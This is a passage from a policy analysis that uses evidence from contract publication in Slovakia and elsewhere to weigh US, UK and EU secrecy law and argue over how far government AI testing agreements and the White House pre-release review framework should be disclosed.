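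Parliament also limited what the parties could do to keep a contract secret. Marking information in such a contract as confidential does not make it confidential in commercial law, and publishing the contract does not count as a breach of trade secrets. The parties also cannot avoid the rule by choosing another country's law to govern the contract. A public body may still leave out clauses that the freedom of information act protects, and those clauses take effect without being published.

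The penalty distinguishes this law from those that several resource-rich countries have ignored. A Slovak supplier can't rely on its contract until the text is public, so a supplier that wants to get paid has a reason to check the register. The penalty is a weaker deterrent when both sides prefer secrecy and trust each other to perform, because neither expects to need a court to enforce the contract.

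Thirty-seven members of parliament challenged the rule in April 2011. According to the Slovak constitutional court's decision, *PL. ÚS 94/2011-20* (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky, 2011), they supported publication but objected to the penalty. They argued that it punished a good-faith supplier for the public body's failure to publish. A ministry that regretted a deal could even escape it by not publishing the contract for three months. The supplier's right to publish in the Commercial Journal resolves much of this problem, but the members thought it inadequate because the supplier would have to check whether the contract had been published. They preferred a fine on the public body alone. They withdrew the challenge within weeks, and the court ended the case.

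### Who read the contracts

*Not in force until published online* (2015), by Gabriel Šípoš, Samuel Spáč and Martin Kollárik, is Transparency International Slovakia's evaluation of the first four years of contract publication in the country. The anti-corruption organisation favours publication, but it reported failures as well as successes. The Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015) summarises the evaluation. Central authorities had published more than 780,000 contracts and municipalities over a million more, and the central register had cost only €20,000 to create.

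In a poll of around 1,000 people in Slovakia, more than one adult in ten said they had looked at a public contract or receipt online at least once, which equates to about 480,000 people. The true share could easily be two percentage points higher or lower. Drawing on the same researchers and on interviews, *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia* (Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average visit lasted under two minutes and only 2% of visits lasted more than ten. A fifth of visitors came back, but a researcher at the Slovak Governance Institute suspected that many of these were officials uploading documents. Still, about 90,000 people had checked at least five documents, and before the law fewer than 5% of citizens had used their right to request information from public bodies.

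One careful reader can expose a bad contract, so whether journalists and watchdogs used the register matters more than how many people looked at it. Mentions of procurement in mainstream media rose 26%, from 1,398 in 2007–2010 to 1,765 in 2011–2014. Some of this rise probably had causes other than the register. In December 2011 tens of thousands of Slovaks protested after leaked documents showed politicians and oligarchs sharing out kickbacks, according to Open Society Foundations' *Once Riddled with Corruption, Slovakia Sets a New Standard for Transparency*. Because that scandal came from a leak, newspapers would have covered it heavily even without the register.

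In some cases, publishing contracts led to accountability. Published contracts helped reveal that a public buyer had paid a shell company linked to a senior politician double the normal price for CT scanners. Contracts for expensive seafood, cognac and luxury cars were cancelled after the media reported on them. Readers could compare the scanners' price with the normal one, and they needed no training to object to the luxury purchases.

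Media organisations and watchdogs told Clare and colleagues that corruption often went unpunished even after it became public. Peter Kunder of the Fair-Play Alliance, a Slovak watchdog, thought that by then weak courts, weak policing and weak public pressure were a bigger problem than the publication of information.

### Missing appendices and growing exemptions

Transparency International checked almost 1,100 contracts from state-owned companies and municipalities and found that nearly a fifth were incomplete online, often because an appendix was missing. A third were not machine-readable, which made them hard to search. Some contracts disappeared or changed without notice. Amendments often appeared with no link to the original contract, so a reader might not learn what they amended.

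The Slovak penalty therefore seems to work better for getting contracts published at all than for making sure they are complete. A supplier will notice if its contract is missing from the register, but it has little reason to complain about a missing appendix. EITI countries, which had no such penalty, also had trouble getting annexes and amendments published.

The exemptions grew from seven to 20 within about a year. State-owned companies, for instance, now have to publish only contracts outside their core business. They had complained that they could not compete if rivals saw their terms, and Bratislava's state-owned airport claimed that its biggest customer, the airline Ryanair, might leave if the airport had to disclose their pricing agreement. Some changes were sensible. Mayors of small towns had struggled to post a copy of every order and receipt, and from 2012 they could publish a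 simple list instead. The airport's complaint was different because a public body that depended heavily on one private partner was arguing for that partner's preference.

### Whether publication raised competition

Competition for Slovak contracts rose after the law. The share of tenders that attracted only one bid fell from over half in 2010 to about a third in 2014, while the average number of bidders rose from 1.6 to 3.7. Restricted tenders and direct purchases fell from 21% of all tenders to under 4%.

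Publication was not the only cause of the improvement. Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study* (2013) notes that Slovakia also moved its tenders onto a single electronic portal and introduced reverse auctions, in which suppliers bid the price down. In April 2011, another reform lowered the threshold for applying national procurement rules to construction contracts from €120,000 to €20,000, and made electronic auctions compulsory for the largest contracts. The new government also replaced hundreds of officials before it fell in October.

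Adam and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the publication rule. They compared contracts from the year before the rule began with contracts from the year after, matching them on characteristics such as value, sector and type of buyer. They made the comparison with a broad sample and then with a narrower one that excluded contracts below €30,000 and buyers that appeared in the data only after the rule began.

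| Measure | Broad sample | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a single bidder | No significant change | Down 19 percentage points |
| Bids per contract | Up by one | Up by two |
| Procedures not open to all bidders | Down 16 percentage points | No significant change |
| Final price relative to the estimate | Down 1.9 percentage points (weak evidence) | No significant change |

Only the rise in bids appears in both samples. The data behind it are incomplete, since more than a third of contracts lacked a bid count at some points in the period, and compulsory electronic auctions could have caused the rise just as well. The researchers declined to treat the estimates as effects of the publication rule, which seems right.

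Adam and colleagues also studied reforms in Mexico and Paraguay that put procurement data into a standard format on a new portal, and found no consistent short-term benefit. In Paraguay, firms that had won contracts before won slightly more often after the reform. They concluded that more data is unlikely to improve procurement quickly in a country that already publishes a lot. This conclusion is less discouraging for AI agreements, where the public starts with almost nothing. They also measured effects for no more than a year, and journalists and rival firms may need longer to learn to use a new source.

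### Advertising a contract before the award

In 2007 Slovakia's construction ministry advertised a tender worth €119.5 million on a notice board in a hallway of its building, which was closed to the public. A firm with close ties to the leader of a governing party won. The procedure came to light more than a year later and the procurement office invalidated it, according to Clare and colleagues. Publishing the signed contract would have exposed the deal sooner, but advertising the tender publicly might have prevented it, because other firms would have known they could bid.

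Italian rules allowed researchers to measure what an advertisement does. Coviello and Mariniello (2014), in *Publicity requirements in public procurement*, studied a requirement to advertise auctions above a certain value in the region's official gazette and two provincial newspapers. For smaller auctions, a notice board at the authority could be enough. Their method, called regression discontinuity, compares auctions on either side of the threshold:

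effect = (average outcome just above the threshold) − (average outcome just below it)

A road repair worth slightly more than the threshold should be much like one worth slightly less, apart from the advertisement. If the number of bidders jumps at the threshold, the advertisement is the likely cause. The comparison would be misleading if officials lowered their estimates to stay below the threshold, or if something else changed at the same value. Coviello and Mariniello also looked for jumps at made-up thresholds, where there should be none, and this test supported their results.

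Advertised auctions drew more bidders and ended with larger discounts for the authority. In an early draft titled *Does Publicity Affect Competition?*, Coviello and Mariniello (2008) estimated that moving from local to regional publicity raised the number of bidders by 50% and cut the price by a further 5%. Winners of advertised auctions were more likely to be large and to come from outside the region, and these companies tended to win repeatedly and gain market share. On the available measures, the lower prices did not harm the authorities, since the share of work that finished late or went to subcontractors did not rise.

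In the European study *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement*, Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues (2020) examined more than 3.5 million government contracts from 2006 to 2015. They scored how much each buyer disclosed in its call for tenders and how much it disclosed about the outcome, then compared both scores with signs of corruption risk, such as a tender with only one bidder. More disclosure was associated with lower risk, but nearly all of the association came from what buyers published before the award. Adam and colleagues conclude from this that data about bidding opportunities matters most to firms, which are motivated and able to act on it.

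This finding is awkward for advocates of contract disclosure, because a signed contract only provides information after the award. But the measure of risk, single bidding, favours early information. Firms can't bid for a tender they haven't heard of, so good advertising reduces single bidding almost automatically. Publishing the contract afterwards could still discourage a supplier from delivering poor work, but that effect wouldn't show up in a count of bidders.

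### Lower prices and later delivery

In July 2015 the EU made its past procurement notices available for bulk download in a convenient format (Sanchez-Graells, *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*). Most of the information was already public, but a journalist or a rival firm could now sort through years of purchases at once. EU rules cover only contracts above certain values, so Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023) used smaller contracts as a comparison group in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*. Their reasoning is similar to that in Rauter's study of oil and mining payments.

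Officials became more likely to award the large contracts through open bidding. The pattern of the increase suggests that scrutiny by campaign groups and investigative journalists was one cause.

*Can open data improve procurement outcomes?* (Acquisition Talk, 2020) reproduces the abstract of the study's 2019 draft, which found that prices fell and officials more often chose the lowest bidder, but suppliers then delivered with more delays and renegotiated the price more often. These problems were worse with new suppliers, with complex projects, and where officials had awarded the contract on price alone. The draft concluded that open data lowers the initial price but does not necessarily direct public contracts to the best suppliers.

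Suppose an official has to choose between a bid of €9 million and a bid of €10 million from a firm with a better record. The official takes the lower bid, and the work finishes four months late at a renegotiated price of €10.5 million. Anyone who reads only the award notice will count a saving of €1 million. A reader would also need the amendment and the completion date to see that the choice actually lost half a million euros and four months.

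One possible explanation is that officials under scrutiny improve what outsiders can easily measure and neglect the rest. An award notice shows the procedure, the number of bids and the price, all of which a database can sort by, but not whether the chosen firm is any good. A simpler explanation is that new firms bid too low because they underestimated the work. Both may be true, and the stronger effect in price-only awards is consistent with either.

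Wider competition need not lower quality. The Italian study found no increase in delays. *The impact of electronic procurement of public works contracts*, a study of India and Indonesia, found almost the opposite of the European result. Moving procurement online did not lower prices there, but roads in India were better and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays, apparently because different firms were winning the contracts.

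The European result is still a reason to be careful about which terms of an AI agreement to publish. If the public could see only the number of testing days, a developer could give CAISI all 30 days with an early version of the model, and the record would look excellent. Publishing the model version and the state of its safeguards along with the length of access would make this harder. NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations has the same weakness as a count of testing days, because a centre that ran twice as many tests at half the depth would appear to be doing better.

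### Readers who can punish

The best test of whether scrutiny works without a power to punish comes from Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 villages that were about to build a road with public money. Before work began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. He also randomly chose villages to receive hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending. Some of these invitations came with anonymous comment forms.

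Engineers estimated how much money had gone missing by taking samples from the finished roads, working out what the materials and labour should have cost, and comparing this with the village's accounts. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The invitations had little effect overall. They reduced missing wages but not missing spending on materials, and materials made up about three quarters of the total. Villagers know whether they were paid and have a strong reason to complain if they were not, but people at a meeting cannot see that gravel is missing from under the road surface, and each of them loses only a little from it.

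The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of punishment because the auditors, unlike the villagers, could not only refer an official for prosecution but also had access to the accounts and knew how to read them. They also presented their findings at a public village meeting, so embarrassment may have been part of the deterrent. The experiment does show that inviting people to scrutinise spending achieves little when they lack both expertise and power. The audits also had a side effect that recalls the European study, as officials in audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives.

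Citizens' groups may be more effective when an authority backs them. In Peru, Paul Lagunes worked with Proética, an anti-corruption group, in an experiment with 200 district governments. Proética sent half of them letters telling them that it was monitoring one of their public works. It couldn't punish officials itself, but those who read the letters had reason to think that someone else would. The districts that received letters spent about half as much on the works as the others, though an effect this large needs replication before anyone relies on its size. Adam and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data on contract performance helps when it reaches local groups that have the support of law enforcement.

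A court can punish a failure to publish but still act too late. During the pandemic, the British health department bought protective equipment and other supplies quickly, often without competition, and published many of the contracts late. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, took the health secretary to the High Court. In February 2021 the court ruled that he had acted unlawfully, because procurement rules required the department to publish a notice within 30 days of each award and it had missed that deadline in a substantial number of cases. The judge acknowledged the pressure on officials but held that publication was just as important in a pandemic.

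The ruling confirmed that publication deadlines are legally enforceable, but it cancelled no contract and came months after many of the purchases. Under the Slovak rule, late publication delays the contract itself, which gives the parties a more immediate reason to publish on time, though the exemption for emergencies might well have covered these purchases. Timing would matter even more for a testing agreement. If the public learns the terms of access two months after a model's release, no one can use them to object to that release.

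### What carries over to AI agreements

Most of the gains these studies measured came from competition. More firms learned of an opportunity from an advertisement or a database, more of them bid, and the price fell. Developers don't bid against each other for testing agreements. Five have signed them with CAISI, and a sixth that read the terms couldn't offer its own model for testing in place of a rival's. Defence contracts are closer to ordinary procurement, since the Pentagon chooses among suppliers. A smaller company might learn from published contracts what the department had accepted from larger ones and offer better terms. But very few companies can build a frontier model, so it is hard to imagine anything like the 50% rise in bidders estimated in Coviello and Mariniello's draft.

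Readers of AI agreements will also lack a benchmark. The Slovak scanners were a scandal because anyone could find out what scanners normally cost, but there is no established standard for how long testers should have with an unreleased model. The nearest substitute would be the other developers' agreements. If four developers promised access to a model without its safeguards, readers would notice that a fifth had not. But if all five had negotiated equally weak terms, comparing them would not reveal the weakness, and outsiders would have to ask testers how much access they need.

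Procurement and AI agreements also differ in the harm that disclosure is meant to prevent. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Open Contracting* (2022), a research review, opens with the question of whether open contracting has made countries more efficient and given them value for money. The individual studies measure bids, prices, delays and missing funds, and none tests whether disclosure prevents dangerous conduct. Overpayment happens often enough for statisticians to study, and a government can sometimes recover the money. A poorly tested model may cause no visible harm for a long time and then help somebody attack a hospital's network. Five agreements will never support a comparison like the one Bauhr and colleagues made with 3.5 million contracts, so the case for disclosing AI agreements has to depend more on reasoning about how disclosure would work.

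The practical lessons from Slovakia transfer better. A register costs little to run, but a government will publish only the main document, without appendices and amendments, unless somebody checks. Exemptions tend to multiply when a public body depends on a powerful partner, and CAISI depends on frontier developers at least as much as Bratislava's airport depended on Ryanair. The Slovak penalty of suspending a contract's legal effect would need changing, because a memorandum that binds neither side has little legal effect.

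The government alone can also bear the duty to publish, which removes one reasonable objection from companies. In August 2026 the office of Slovakia's public defender of rights criticised an amendment that had made non-governmental organisations answer requests for information (VOP 2026). It argued that the duty burdened them needlessly and invited harassment, and pointed out that the central register already contained every contract under which they received public grants. If CAISI published its agreements, developers would not have to answer public requests for the text.

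Olken's auditors could both inspect a road and get its builders into trouble. For AI agreements, CAISI can examine a model, but only other bodies, such as Congress, can put much pressure on its developer.

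## How secrecy law treats AI agreements

In Slovakia, most public contracts have no legal effect until they are published. The United States has no such rule for agreements with AI developers, so outsiders who want to read one usually have to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency may refuse only if one of the act's nine exemptions applies. Since 2016, it must also expect release to harm an interest that the exemption protects, unless another law forbids release. If it can reasonably separate the exempt passages from the rest, it has to release the rest. A requester who gets nothing can sue, and the agency then has to justify its refusal to a judge, who may read the record in private.

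These rules favour disclosure, but agencies answer requests slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. A developer may release several models in that time.

### The exemptions that matter most

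Exemption 1 covers records that officials have classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The president sets the classification rules by executive order, and a record is exempt only if officials followed them. Judges can check this, but they usually defer to an official who explains under oath what harm releasing the record could do.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Department of Justice keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted under it. The important one for AI agreements is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about hacking threats. The act requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" that a company shares under it, such as a description of an unrepaired software flaw or a technique for blocking an attack.

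Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from outside. The Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Since 1974, courts had generally required the government to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test by six votes to three. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

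Suppose a developer gave CAISI access to a model on 3 March and released it on 8 March, and a year later a journalist requests the access date. Before 2019, officials would have had to explain how a rival could profit from a year-old date. Now they can argue that the developer never publishes these dates and that CAISI promised to keep them private. The 2016 requirement that agencies foresee harm from disclosure may restore some of the older protection for requesters. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, which would be hard to show for a date that no longer matters commercially.

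The government must also have obtained the information from someone else. A clause that CAISI's own lawyers wrote doesn't become a developer's secret when the developer signs it. Negotiated terms are a harder case, and courts have treated them inconsistently.

Exemption 5 covers internal government memoranda and letters that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. It protects advice from government lawyers, communications with the president and his close advisers, and the drafts and arguments that precede a decision. Its protection for drafts and arguments generally ends once an agency adopts a policy. The Supreme Court said in 1975 that agencies may not keep a body of secret law. FOIA also requires agencies to post their adopted policies even if nobody asks, unless an exemption applies.

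### Extra protection for what companies submit

Congress added further protection for companies that do research or develop prototypes with the government. FOIA cannot compel the release of a company's proposal for a deal under the Pentagon's "other transaction" authority for five years after the department receives it. The same applies to business plans and technical information the company submits in confidence. For the four companies that won prototype contracts in July 2025, the protection should last until about mid-2030, when the models they offered will be long obsolete.

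The statute protects what a company submits, but not the agreement that both sides sign. A contract may restate or attach parts of the company's proposal, so an annex describing how a developer will test its model for the military could be secret even if the main text is not. Annexes to mining contracts and Slovak contracts went missing mostly because nobody checked, but an agency could have a legal reason to leave out an annex to an AI agreement.

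Civilian agencies have a similar power when they sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and a company. NIST used one for the consortium of companies and researchers it set up around its AI Safety Institute. The law forbids the laboratory from releasing a partner's confidential commercial information. The laboratory's director can also keep joint research results secret for up to five years if they would have been a trade secret or confidential had the company produced them.

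Outsiders don't know whether CAISI's testing agreements take this form. If they do, CAISI could withhold its own scientists' findings about a model's dangers for five years. Outsiders would want to know about such a term before relying on any promise by CAISI to share what it learns. The term contains no technical information, so it could be public even if the findings were not.

### Protect Democracy's request

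On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sent a FOIA request about the pre-release framework to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, and to three other agencies: the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the Treasury. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) sought the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also sought the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate repairs to software flaws.

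Protect Democracy had reason to think the framework was not classified. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process for measuring models' abilities, but did not describe the framework itself as classified. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials previewed it the next day for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

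ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The export control bureau and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resend its request by other means. The group sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to order them to produce the records by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that winning later would be of little use. New models were already passing through the review, and each was released under rules that outsiders could not examine in time. Congress was also debating whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act, which provided legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on and was due to expire on 30 September.

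The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, documents given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for every record naming a company considered for either programme, which should have made the search much easier.

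ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, saying it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The Information reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Protect Democracy posted ONCD's letter and its Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record with a description and the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index's contents.

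| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Although the records are secret, the index shows that messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished the rules. The government pointed only to the draft executive order for the legal authority behind the two programmes. That draft was written nine days before President Trump signed the final version. Other legal advice may exist, but ONCD did not list any, nor did it list any GOLD EAGLE terms.

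Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions as of 6 November, and there appears to have been none since. The reply took 84 days, which is quick by current FOIA standards, but Protect Democracy had to sue to get even a list of the withheld material.

### Whether the framework can be unclassified and still exempt

Exemption 1 applies only to classified records, so the official's August remark is hard to reconcile with the October letter. The official may have been wrong. A judge would give an anonymous remark to a reporter little weight against a sworn statement that the document was properly classified.

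Officials could also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested it. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official. A judge would probably want to know who classified the framework and when.

Or perhaps a few lines are classified, such as a reference to the capability threshold, and the official was describing the rest. That would be the most natural explanation, but it doesn't fit ONCD's position that it could release nothing. The 2009 order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so removing those from a seven-page text should take minutes.

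The government's dealings with companies add to the doubt. Officials could lawfully have shown a classified framework to company staff with security clearances. But most of the 28 messages about trusted partners were emails, and officials are not allowed to send classified information by ordinary email. Unless they used a secure network that reached every developer concerned, they either mishandled secrets or only later began treating the messages as secret.

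Exemption 3 fits the framework poorly. The cybersecurity act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, whereas officials wrote the framework and shared it with companies. A few passages might repeat information a company submitted under the act, but it is hard to believe that all seven pages do.

Exemption 5 also looks weak for this document. The White House had called the framework complete, so it was no longer a draft, and officials had gone through it with outsiders who had their own commercial interests. The privilege for presidential communications is more promising for the government because it can cover final documents. An agency can use it to withhold a record that reflects the president's communications with his close advisers. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who filed his own request for the framework,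 therefore oversimplified when he told Mitchell that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege. Still, a federal judge ruled in 2013 that the privilege did not cover an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely within the government. A framework that officials had shown to private companies would be even harder to protect under this privilege.

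If officials properly classified the whole framework, exemption 1 keeps it secret despite the weaknesses in their other arguments. Otherwise, Protect Democracy has a good claim to most of the text. It is much less likely to obtain the draft executive order, which is the kind of document exemption 5 exists to protect.

The messages about trusted partners fall somewhere between these. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. Suppose a developer submitted 40 customers and the government cleared 25. The names are the developer's commercial information, and after *Argus Leader* a court would probably protect them. But the government, not the developer, decided that the other 15 should wait, so it is harder to call the number of refusals and the reasons for them the developer's secrets.

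### How British law differs

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions similar to the American ones, but several require officials to weigh the public interest. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests. Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security. Officials may refuse a request under either section only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A US judge who finds that exemption 1 or 4 applies does not weigh the two. A British requester could concede that publishing a testing clause would harm a developer commercially and still win by showing that the public would gain more from disclosure.

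Other British exemptions are stricter. Section 23 covers information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, regardless of the public interest in disclosing it. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. If the centre helps test a model, section 23 might cover the clauses that describe its role.

Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from somebody else and could not release without a breach of confidence that a court would punish. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that it did not cover an agreement between Derry City Council's airport and Ryanair, which the council had refused to release. The tribunal held that the two sides had made the agreement together, so the council had not obtained its terms from Ryanair. It accepted that release could harm commercial interests but decided that the public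 interest favoured disclosure. On the same reasoning, AISI could not withhold a signed testing agreement merely because the developer regarded it as confidential, though section 41 might cover a technical annex written by the developer.

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, goes further by requiring public bodies to publish without waiting for a request. They must publish most contracts worth more than £5 million, and any later changes to them. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if there is an overriding public interest in doing so, and other information on national security grounds.

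But the act covers only purchases. The UK memorandum with OpenAI involves no payment, so the science ministry published it by choice. AISI's testing arrangements are voluntary and probably fall outside the act for the same reason. British law therefore requires more disclosure about buying an AI system for a tax office than about testing whether a new model can help somebody build a weapon.

### The case for secrecy

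Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the standards behind the government's evaluations remain classified. There are good reasons for this. A hostile government could learn from a published threshold which hacking tasks US officials consider dangerous, and perhaps which ones they think existing defences cannot stop. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train a model to score just below the threshold.

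Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it wanted only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. That architecture would cover the text itself, who takes part and on what terms, and how officials decide who gets access. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, similarly told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works.

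People briefed on the framework have already described some of this architecture to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs. Disclosing that logs are kept probably wouldn't help an attacker. A description of the storage site could, but officials could black it out.

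A coalition of 28 groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for somewhat more in a letter to President Trump on 9 September. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The request conflicts with the best argument for secrecy if "standards" includes the scores that make a model covered, but not if it means only the general criteria. The letter doesn't specify which, and that may have made it easier for such different groups to sign.

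The argument for withholding customer lists is also stronger than it first appears. A rival could use a list of trusted partners to find customers to poach. More seriously, an attacker who learned that a regional electricity company had early access to a model with exceptional hacking abilities could try to steal that access by breaking into the company. The list would also reveal, by omission, which companies had not yet had a chance to find their own weaknesses with the model.

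This counts against part of what Protect Democracy wants, because the identity of trusted partners is not really architecture. The group wants the names because it worries that officials might favour certain companies or foreign governments, and published criteria would not show whether they had. But the government could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each sector now, then release most of the names once the model is generally available and early access no longer gives anyone an advantage. In the meantime, a congressional committee could read the full list in confidence. Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

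Another argument for secrecy is that officials are more candid, and give better advice, when they can suggest a bad idea without it becoming public. Publishing unfinished rules might also make them defend early mistakes. Defenders of the secrecy have pointed out that the framework is still evolving, as Mitchell reported, and a column in Semafor argued that the government isn't hiding much because there is not yet much to hide. In September, people who spoke to Axios still had basic questions about the process, including how a developer should approach the government (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

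This is a good reason to protect drafts and internal emails, which Protect Democracy's narrowed request mostly does not seek, but it is not a good reason to withhold a text that officials have called complete and previewed for companies. Officials could publish the text with a date and replace it when it changes. If it leaves important questions open, outsiders would benefit from knowing that, and some might be able to help.

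The hardest argument against disclosure to answer is that companies might stop volunteering, since they are free to stay out of the framework. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington gave stronger protection to information that companies provide voluntarily, partly because they might otherwise stop providing it. Developers also have understandable reasons for discretion. If the public learned that a company had submitted a model for review, rivals and investors could guess its release date weeks early. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A leak of that kind could move a great deal of money at such a time.

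That is a reason to delay publishing the date on which a company submits a model. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework, a common set of rules that several large developers have already seen. Publishing the framework would not expose one company's plans to another. A developer might still prefer to keep the rules secret so that the public could not notice when it departed from them, but exemption 4 does not protect an interest in avoiding that scrutiny. Brad Carson argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that rules can restrain companies only if people outside those companies know what the rules are.

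CAISI's individual testing agreements are a harder case. A developer may have negotiated a concession, such as a shorter test for minor updates. If the agreement were published, its rivals would demand the same concession, which could weaken testing across the industry. Or the developer might have accepted an unusually strong duty, and publication would put pressure on the others to match it. Outsiders can't tell which effect would be larger because they haven't read the agreements.

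### How an EU court handled the vaccine contracts

A court can examine a powerful supplier's secrets without having to choose between disclosing the whole contract and disclosing nothing. In 2020 and 2021 the European Commission bought Covid-19 vaccines on behalf of EU countries from a small number of manufacturers. It later released the contracts with many passages blacked out. Several members of the European Parliament and a group of private citizens brought separate cases to see the rest. On 17 July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled partly in their favour in both cases, *Auken and Others v Commission* and *Courtois and Others v Commission*.

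EU law lets the Commission refuse access to a document if releasing it would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The court did not accept the manufacturers' importance or the general sensitivity of the contracts as sufficient reasons to refuse access. It asked how releasing each disputed kind of clause would specifically and actually harm the companies.

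Some clauses required EU countries to reimburse a manufacturer that had to pay damages for a defective vaccine. The court pointed out that the reason for these clauses was already public. Governments had asked manufacturers to develop vaccines unusually fast and had agreed to carry some of the risk. The court found that the Commission had not shown how fuller access would harm the companies. It also found that the Commission had not adequately explained why people could not read the rules on donating and reselling doses, or the definitions of "wilful misconduct" and "best reasonable efforts" in some contracts.

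The definitions are especially relevant to AI agreements. A promise of 30 days' testing before release means little to readers who can't see how the agreement defines "release". The same is true of a promise to deliver doses using "best reasonable efforts". Definitions also seldom contain trade secrets.

The people who negotiated the contracts had signed declarations that they had no conflicts of interest, and the Commission had released these with the names removed. The court also held that the public needed the names and professional roles to check the declarations. Trusted partners have a better claim to anonymity than public officials, but the court's reasoning could apply to the officials who choose those partners.

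The court annulled the Commission's decisions only in part, so the Commission could keep the redactions it had explained well enough. Protect Democracy and the coalition have asked the White House for something close to this. ONCD, however, gave broad reasons for withholding a seven-page document in full.

The comparison has limits. The manufacturers had already signed binding contracts, so they could not withhold the vaccines in response to publication, whereas an AI developer can leave a voluntary framework. The dispute also concerned commercial interests and privacy, and judges are generally less willing to question officials' judgments about national security. The process was also slow. The court ruled nearly four years after the Commission signed its first vaccine contract, and the Commission then appealed.

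## Terms on testing and audit access

The EU court reviewed the vaccine contracts one type of clause at a time. Testing agreements need the same kind of review, because "access to a model" can mean many things. Evaluation access covers what a tester may use, how long it may use it, and what it may publish. Eight terms largely determine how useful a test is.

| Term | What outsiders could check if it were public | What they still couldn't check |
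|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Whether a released model fits the definition | Whether the developer has unreleased models that also fit |
| Time before release | Whether testers had the promised time, if they also publish their start date | How well the testers used it |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether testers were entitled to a model without safeguards | Whether the developer really removed them all |
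| Internal information | Which records testers could ask for | Whether the developer held something back |
| Who else in government sees the results | Whether intelligence agencies, for example, receive them | What those agencies do with them |
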